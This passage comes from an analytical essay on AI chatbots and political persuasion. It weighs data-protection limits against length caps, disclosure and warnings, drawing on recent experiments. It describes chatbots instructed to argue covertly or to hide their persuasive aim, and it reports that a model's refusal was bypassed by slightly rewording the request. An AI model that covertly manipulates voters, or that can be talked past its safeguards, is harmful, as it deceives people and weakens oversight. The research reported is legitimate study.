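The researchers estimate that video advertisements cost $100 per person persuaded, which is more than their estimate for the chatbot. They assume that a video keeps only 1 per cent of its effect outside a survey, where people pay less attention, but that the chatbot keeps all of its effect. The 1 per cent figure was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked, and the median was 14 per cent. With the median answer, an advertisement would have an effect of 0.7 percentage points and, at 5 cents a view, would cost about $7 per person persuaded, less than the chatbot.

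The researchers acknowledge both assumptions. In these estimates, "persuaded" also means that someone changed their answer about tuition fees, which is easier than changing their vote.

Newer models may have made chatbot conversations more cost-effective. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. On the same immigration question, the four models in the first experiment raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. If the same share of that effect lasted, the chatbot's cost per person persuaded would fall by about a third. The gap between the most and least persuasive models was 3.6 points, so choosing a better model could matter more than having the profile in the invented campaign.

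These experiments also qualify the finding that facts persuade best. Telling the models to argue from information made no clear difference overall, but it reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points.

Neither set of experiments compared a profiled audience with an unprofiled one, but the prices show what losing a profile might cost. At $2.64 each, the hypothetical campaign's 100,000 conversations cost $264,000. To make up for the fall from 9.6 to 8.8 points, the party would need about 9,100 more conversations, which would cost another $24,000. The ban would make persuasion about 9 per cent more expensive, provided the party could find more people willing to talk at the same price.

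A profile might save more money if it predicted who would start a conversation. In the Meta test without a reward, nearly all of the $3.68 went to advertising. Doubling the share of people who responded would halve the advertising cost and cut the cost per person persuaded from $74 to about $37. But a platform's delivery algorithm already directs ads to likely responders, so a campaign's own profile might add little. In the EU, the Political Advertising Regulation requires consent for both the delivery algorithm and the campaign's profile.

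### How few people reply

It is hard to find people willing to talk with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues showed the advertisement that offered a reward to 8,253 people, and only 73 (0.9 per cent) sent the chatbot at least two messages. The recruitment platform Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States.

A real campaign had a similar response rate. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used a chatbot to text voters it had identified as "undecided". The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 responded, also about 0.9 per cent (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). Taylor won easily, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the texts contributed or whether "undecided" voters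 were a better audience than others would have been.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that 1.7 per cent of the voters one campaign targeted in the midterms replied to its chatbot. The vendor Vector Political reports a reply rate of 5 to 10 per cent, and told NPR that 10 to 20 per cent of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. Even at those rates, only 0.5 to 2 per cent of recipients exchange that many.

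Low response rates reduce the value of choosing an audience. At Wisconsin's rate, 100,000 conversations would take about 11 million texts, nearly twice the state's population. The number of voters would limit such a party before its budget did, so it might as well text everyone whose number it has. Voters then decide for themselves who takes part by replying. A profile is worth more when each contact is expensive, as with a canvasser's visit, or when the campaign wants only a few conversations.

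Tadepalli goes further and argues that AI persuasion hardly works outside studies. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, about 90 per cent of it on the Republican side, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about chatbots because most of the money bought advertisements rather than conversations, and the Republicans might have done worse without them. The low response rates are a better reason to doubt that results from paid participants carry over to elections.

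### Choosing the moment

A campaign can gain a good deal from timing without knowing anything about individuals. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations lost more than half their effect within a month. If a campaign talks to voters just before polling day instead of a month earlier, more than twice as much of the effect remains when they vote. Personal data would help if voters decide at different times, or if some vote early by post.

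Repeated contact could renew a persuasive effect as it fades. But to continue a conversation with Elena about rents, the party has to keep a record of her political opinion. Data-protection law therefore restricts a second conversation that builds on the first more than it restricts the first. How much persuasion this prevents depends on how much more persuasive the record makes the second conversation, which the studies of longer contact have not measured for politics.

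### Eight weeks of covert argument

An assistant that people use every day already has their attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what an assistant could do with that access. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks and randomly divided them into three groups. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups afterward had a single conversation that openly tried to persuade them.

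The covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The study does not show how much personal data add to persuasion, because it had no comparison group whose covert chatbot lacked them. Every covert chatbot knew the person's view and argued against it. The result shows that knowing someone's opinion and having eight weeks of access to them do not guarantee much persuasion, but it leaves open whether a richer profile would have helped.

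The covert effect may have been small because the policy seldom came up, rather than because covert arguments are weak. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users take part in an openly persuasive conversation.

That is reasonable for a campaign that has to find willing listeners, but less reassuring about whoever controls a popular assistant. If 1 per cent of the people a campaign contacts have an open conversation and move 21 points, the average shift among everyone contacted is 0.21 points. An assistant that covertly moved all its users by 1 point would have almost five times that effect on an audience of the same size. This comparison is rough because the 1-point estimate is so small. It still suggests that a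 large audience can matter more than a persuasive conversation, and the assistant's developer would not need a political profile to choose that audience.

### Five days with a personalized model

Google DeepMind researchers did vary personal data over time, though on a different subject. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the model received a summary of the person's earlier conversations. For another, it received a description based on a questionnaire about the person's life, habits and personality, which typically took 26 minutes. For the remaining group, the model had only the personal information people shared that day.

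Repeated use did more than personalization to change how competent and useful people found the model and how close they felt to it. The kind of personalization did affect how much people disclosed and how receptive they were to advice. This could matter for politics, because a person who tells an assistant more gives it more material for later persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues in which giving an AI access to previous chats led people to see it more as a friend than as a tool.

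But the model was giving advice, not trying to move everyone towards a fixed position, and five days is short. The researchers also designed the study to detect differences of at least 0.3 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point opinion scale, that is 4.5 points, about ten times the effect of personal data in the British experiments, so the study could easily miss a politically useful gain.

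### A chatbot that reads the body

A persuader could also collect new data during the conversation without the person saying anything. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) put 24 people in virtual-reality headsets that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the person had chosen from a list on subjects such as education and the cost of living. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone.

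The researchers varied whether the chatbot had personal data, but the data were signals sensed during the conversation, and the chatbot had no prior profile. With the signals, people moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved at least one point towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the difference would be about 9.5 points, more than the full effect of a typical chatbot in the British experiments. An effect this large in a study of 24 people will probably shrink in a bigger one. The signals also may not have caused it. When the researchers withheld them, they also removed the instruction to infer the person's state, which could explain part of the gain. The chatbot also asked fewer questions with sensing on, which may have made it sound more confident.

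If the effect is real, a ban on political profiling would do little to prevent it, because a raised heart rate does not reveal how someone votes. Heart-rate data might instead be protected as health data, which Article 9 also covers.

### Claims about memory that nobody has tested

Four claims matter for the law and remain untested:

- An assistant that remembers months of conversations is more persuasive on politics than one that forgets them.
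- Repeated open conversations keep adding to the effect, instead of levelling off after the first.
- A chatbot with a memory can pick moments when a person is easier to persuade.
- A political profile finds responsive voters better than neighbourhood statistics do.

Existing chat logs cannot settle whether repeated contact with an assistant changes people's views. They record natural behaviour over long periods, but they are not designed to show causes, as *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out. If people who have used an assistant for a year tend to share its views, it may have persuaded them, or those who disagreed may have stopped using it.

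A trial of the first two claims could follow volunteers who use the same assistant for three months. Researchers would randomize whether it remembers nothing, everything, or everything except political opinions. They would also randomize whether it openly argues for a policy every week, once or not at all. The volunteers would know that it might try to persuade them, and researchers would survey them a month after the last conversation. The version that forgets only political opinions is the most useful for lawmakers because it matches what a strict data rule would require. If it persuaded as well as the full-memory version, the rule would protect privacy without making the assistant less persuasive.

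The trial would have nine groups. To detect a difference of 2 percentage points between two of them, each would need about 900 people who complete the final survey. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, about a third of participants dropped out before the five-week follow-up. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit more than 12,000 people. Testing the third claim would also require comparing an assistant that chooses when to raise the policy with one that raises it at random times.

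A party could test the choice of audience by splitting its contact list at random into three parts. It would select people from one part by profile, from another by neighbourhood and from the last at random, and send the same number of texts to each group. The chatbot would then discuss the rent freeze with a random half of those who replied and an unrelated subject with the rest. Counting replies would show whether people selected by profile were more willing to talk, and surveys afterwards would show whether they were more willing to change their minds. A British party could probably run this test lawfully. In most of the EU, a party could include only people who had consented to profiling, and they may respond differently from people who hadn't.

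## How data limits compare with other limits on AI persuasion

In the British experiments, removing a chatbot's access to personal data reduced its persuasive effect by only about 5 per cent. Researchers found that two other measures did more. Making a chatbot write as briefly and slowly as a person cut its effect by about 30 per cent, and telling people that it was trying to change their minds cut it by half. But campaigns have more to gain from breaking rules that require these more effective measures, and neither measure limits the data a party keeps on voters.

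### Limiting speed and length

The evidence on speed comes from the 2026 experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders. In three of them, participants discussed one of ten British policies by text with a person or an AI, without being told which. The AI beat every group of people:

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
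| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but it did not significantly improve their results. The AI also did better than professional canvassers in a fourth experiment, in which participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

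Limiting the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed cut its persuasive effect by 4.2 percentage points (interval 2.8 to 5.5). The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

That loss is about ten times the 0.43 percentage points that personal data added in the earlier study. But the two studies used different models and issues, and the newer chatbots were more persuasive to begin with. As a share of the total effect, the cap removed about 30 per cent and the loss of personal data about 5 per cent, a ratio closer to six. The capped AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater, and a campaign could run thousands of copies at once.

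Participants were paid to wait for the slow replies, but a voter who has to wait a minute and a half for each one may leave. A cap might therefore prevent more persuasion in a real campaign than it did in the experiment. But much of the persuasion it prevents would have faded anyway. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. If the benefit of speed fades at the same rate, a cap would prevent about 0.6 points of lasting change per conversation.

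A rule requiring chatbots to be accurate would probably reduce persuasion less. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up. A chatbot could therefore often comply by replacing false claims with true ones. Protecting voters from false beliefs is still a good reason for such a rule.

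### Disclosing the chatbot's purpose

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They presented it as outreach from a campaign and instructed it to persuade with facts and to hide its goal. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the disclosures differed:

| What participants saw | Average shift, on a 100-point scale |
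|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The third group read a card before the chat. It told them that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion, which position it would defend, and that it had been instructed not to admit this. The card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, and a banner repeated its purpose throughout the conversation. Together, the card and banner reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (interval 4.4 to 9.3).

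The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98 per cent of each group knew this, and almost 30 per cent of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one.

The card disclosed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Much of the effect may come from learning that the chatbot was told to hide its aim. A campaign that had to publish its instructions would presumably drop that one, and the card would no longer include its most damaging line. The researchers also chose policies on which earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive. They note that people may get used to such notices.

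AI labels have also made no difference to how persuasive written messages are. In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as paying college athletes. The messages moved opinion by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between readers who saw an AI label, a label naming a human expert, or no label. Only 31 per cent of the readers without a label thought an AI had written the message, so the AI label told many people something new. They may have judged the message by its arguments. Older readers, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

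A label can matter more in a conversation if people would otherwise believe they are talking to a person. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that argued against conspiracy theories about COVID-19. It reduced belief by about 7 points when participants were told it was an AI and about 13 when they were told it was a human. The analysis left out 87 people who doubted that it was human, which may have affected the comparison. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment with 955 people and a wider range of beliefs, which found no significant difference between an "AI" and an "expert". But participants were never told that the expert was human, and only 45 per cent of those assigned to the "expert" clearly described a person.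 A label might therefore do more against covert accounts that pose as tenants than against a party's openly artificial chatbot.

Even disclosing the intent to persuade does not always make persuasion less effective. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot that promoted a random fifth of the catalogue. Without disclosure, 61.2 per cent chose a promoted book, compared with 55.5 per cent when there was a warning and "Sponsored" labels, which was not a significant reduction. The shoppers had less reason to resist than someone whose political opinion is being challenged, since a promoted book might suit them. In the British experiment, people who read the card reported arguing back more in their minds.

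### Warning people about AI in general

A warning can help protect people against political persuasion by AI without revealing anything about a particular chatbot. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may emphasise one side of an issue.

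In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and the warning reduced the shift in their views by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The warning reduced the shift by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. When people were also told which side the model would argue for, the reduction was 3.5 points, not clearly more than with the warning alone.

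Orchinik and Rand report that warnings cut persuasion by 48 per cent (interval 37 to 60). The overall reduction was only 2.1 points, about a quarter of the average shift of 8.4 points without a warning. The two figures differ because the researchers calculated a percentage for each topic before combining them, and opinions moved much further on some topics than on others. The 48 per cent figure may therefore overstate how well warnings work on the topics where chatbots persuade most.

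These warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI generally, but more partisan ones can. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. The conversations moved people towards the economists' view, but the shift was 28 per cent smaller when a message first suggested that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The message also reduced people's trust in AI. A party could use the same tactic to discredit a chatbot that was correcting its claims.

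People may also fail to recognise that anyone is trying to persuade them. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which a writing assistant suggested biased phrases as people wrote essays. The participants' opinions moved towards the bias, and most of them considered the assistant balanced. In an experiment with 1,097 people, warning them before or after they wrote made no difference. A warning to watch for one-sided arguments may do little for people who think the arguments are their own.

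Software could give the warning during the conversation instead. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (*AI Watchdog*, 2026) tested a program that monitors a chat and alerts the user when the chatbot flatters or steers them. Immediate alerts cut compliance with the chatbot's steered recommendations from 71.7 to 53.7 per cent, while explaining the chatbot's tactics beforehand did not significantly help. The experiment had only 150 participants in five groups, and the tasks were planning a trip and researching a presentation, so the result is an early indication at best.

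### What people think of AI campaigning

If voters refused to talk to campaign chatbots, there would be less need for regulation. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine hearing from a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. They varied whether participants would talk to a human or a chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or persuade.

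The chatbot made people rate the contact as less acceptable, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in Britain, and lowered their opinion of the organisation behind it by about half a point. But it had no significant effect on whether they said they would take part. People felt that the contact threatened their freedom to decide mainly when it was openly meant to persuade them, which raised that feeling by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in Britain, compared with 0.19 and 0.27 for the use of AI. People were reacting to a description, so they may act differently when they receive an actual text.

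Public disapproval may not deter parties much either. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found that parties suffered no direct electoral penalty for deceptive uses of AI, although learning about such uses increased support for halting AI development. Part of the backlash therefore falls on AI developers rather than on the party that benefits from the deception.

Disapproval also gives campaigns a reason to resist disclosure. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, people who read the card found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign. A campaign that disclosed honestly would lose half its persuasive effect and some goodwill.

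### Who could impose each measure, and what it would burden

| Measure | Who could impose it | Systems it could reach | What inspectors need | Gain from ignoring it | Speech it burdens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on political profiles | Legislatures | Any system with an identifiable controller | The voter file and the chatbot's instructions, often including personal data | About 0.4 pp per conversation, plus a better choice of audience | Messages to selected people |
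| Cap on length and speed | Legislatures; developers, for models they host | Campaign chatbots | Test conversations, without voters' data | About 4 pp per conversation | Detailed answers, including accurate ones |
| Disclosure of purpose | Legislatures, electoral authorities, platforms, developers | Chatbots with a sponsor | Test conversations and the general instructions | About 7 points per conversation | Every argument the sponsor makes, true or false |
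| AI label | Legislatures, as in the EU | Any chatbot | Test conversations | Little if users already know; perhaps more for covert accounts | Very little |
| General warning | Governments, schools, platforms | All chatbots, including unlawful ones | Nothing from the campaign | None | None directly, but accurate chatbots may also persuade less |

The gains come from different experiments, so they are only rough guides. Nobody has measured how much spending limits or public records of a chatbot's instructions would reduce persuasion.

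The stronger measures in the table can put those who comply at a disadvantage. If Elena's party discloses its chatbot's purpose and a rival does not, the rival's chatbot may be twice as persuasive. Someone who secretly runs an open model on a laptop can ignore a cap as easily as a disclosure rule. A warning from a third party avoids this problem because it also applies to the rule-breaker's chatbot. But people in the experiments read the warning immediately before the conversation, and a leaflet sent by an electoral commission a week earlier may not work as well.

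Inspectors could check a cap or a disclosure with test accounts, without seeing any voter's data. They would still need access to the instructions, because a campaign could describe its purpose misleadingly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They suggest the EU's Political Advertising Regulation as a model, though they think it does not govern chatbots.

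Neither a cap nor a disclosure of purpose suits general-purpose assistants very well. An assistant that waited a minute and a half to send 55 words would be useless for most purposes, and one without a sponsor may have no persuasive goal to disclose. A cap limited to political conversations would require someone to decide which conversations are political.

A cap could also be struck down in the United States because its purpose is to make lawful speech less persuasive, and the Supreme Court objected to that purpose in Vermont's law. A disclosure rule doesn't restrict the arguments themselves. But a federal judge faulted California's deepfake law partly because its required label could fill the screen, and a card that quotes a chatbot's instructions would also take up a lot of space.

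Developers can restrict persuasion without a law by making their models refuse. In test runs before the British disclosure experiment, GPT-5.6 refused five times out of ten to argue that a flat tax should be adopted even if it raised taxes for people on lower incomes. After the researchers slightly reworded the policy, the model complied in all ten runs, so refusals are easy to get around, at least in this case. Refusals could also let a company favour one side of an election, because the company decides which positions its models will defend.

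### Harms that only data limits address

Suppose Elena's party follows every other rule, so its chatbot states its purpose, sends short messages, waits between them and makes only accurate claims. The party can still hold a record that she probably votes Green, which could be leaked, used to discriminate against her or lead her to censor herself. Disclosure and warnings help her think critically about the chatbot's arguments, but they don't reduce these risks. Only limits on collecting, inferring, keeping and sharing the data prevent these harms, and if the guess is wrong, she needs a right to see and correct the file.

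Data limits matter less for other harms. Publishing each chatbot's instructions would do more than data limits to expose contradictory promises. Data limits make it harder for a campaign to exclude individual voters, while public records of the messages let everyone see what others were told. Labels on messages don't help excluded voters, because they never receive the messages.

Conversations also create new records. Hackenburg and colleagues have published only a few example transcripts, because a UK AI Security Institute policy prohibits sharing the rest. The policy exists because transcripts often contain personal data, and because transcripts labeled with how far each person's opinion moved could help someone train a more persuasive model. A campaign that kept its chats and surveyed voters afterwards would have the same kind of data.

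A duty to delete those conversations would therefore protect voters' privacy and make persuasive chatbots harder to train, such as the open models that gained so much from a reward model in the earlier British experiments. A campaign might still be able to train on the transcripts if it first removed everything that could identify the voters, since data-protection law does not cover anonymous text.
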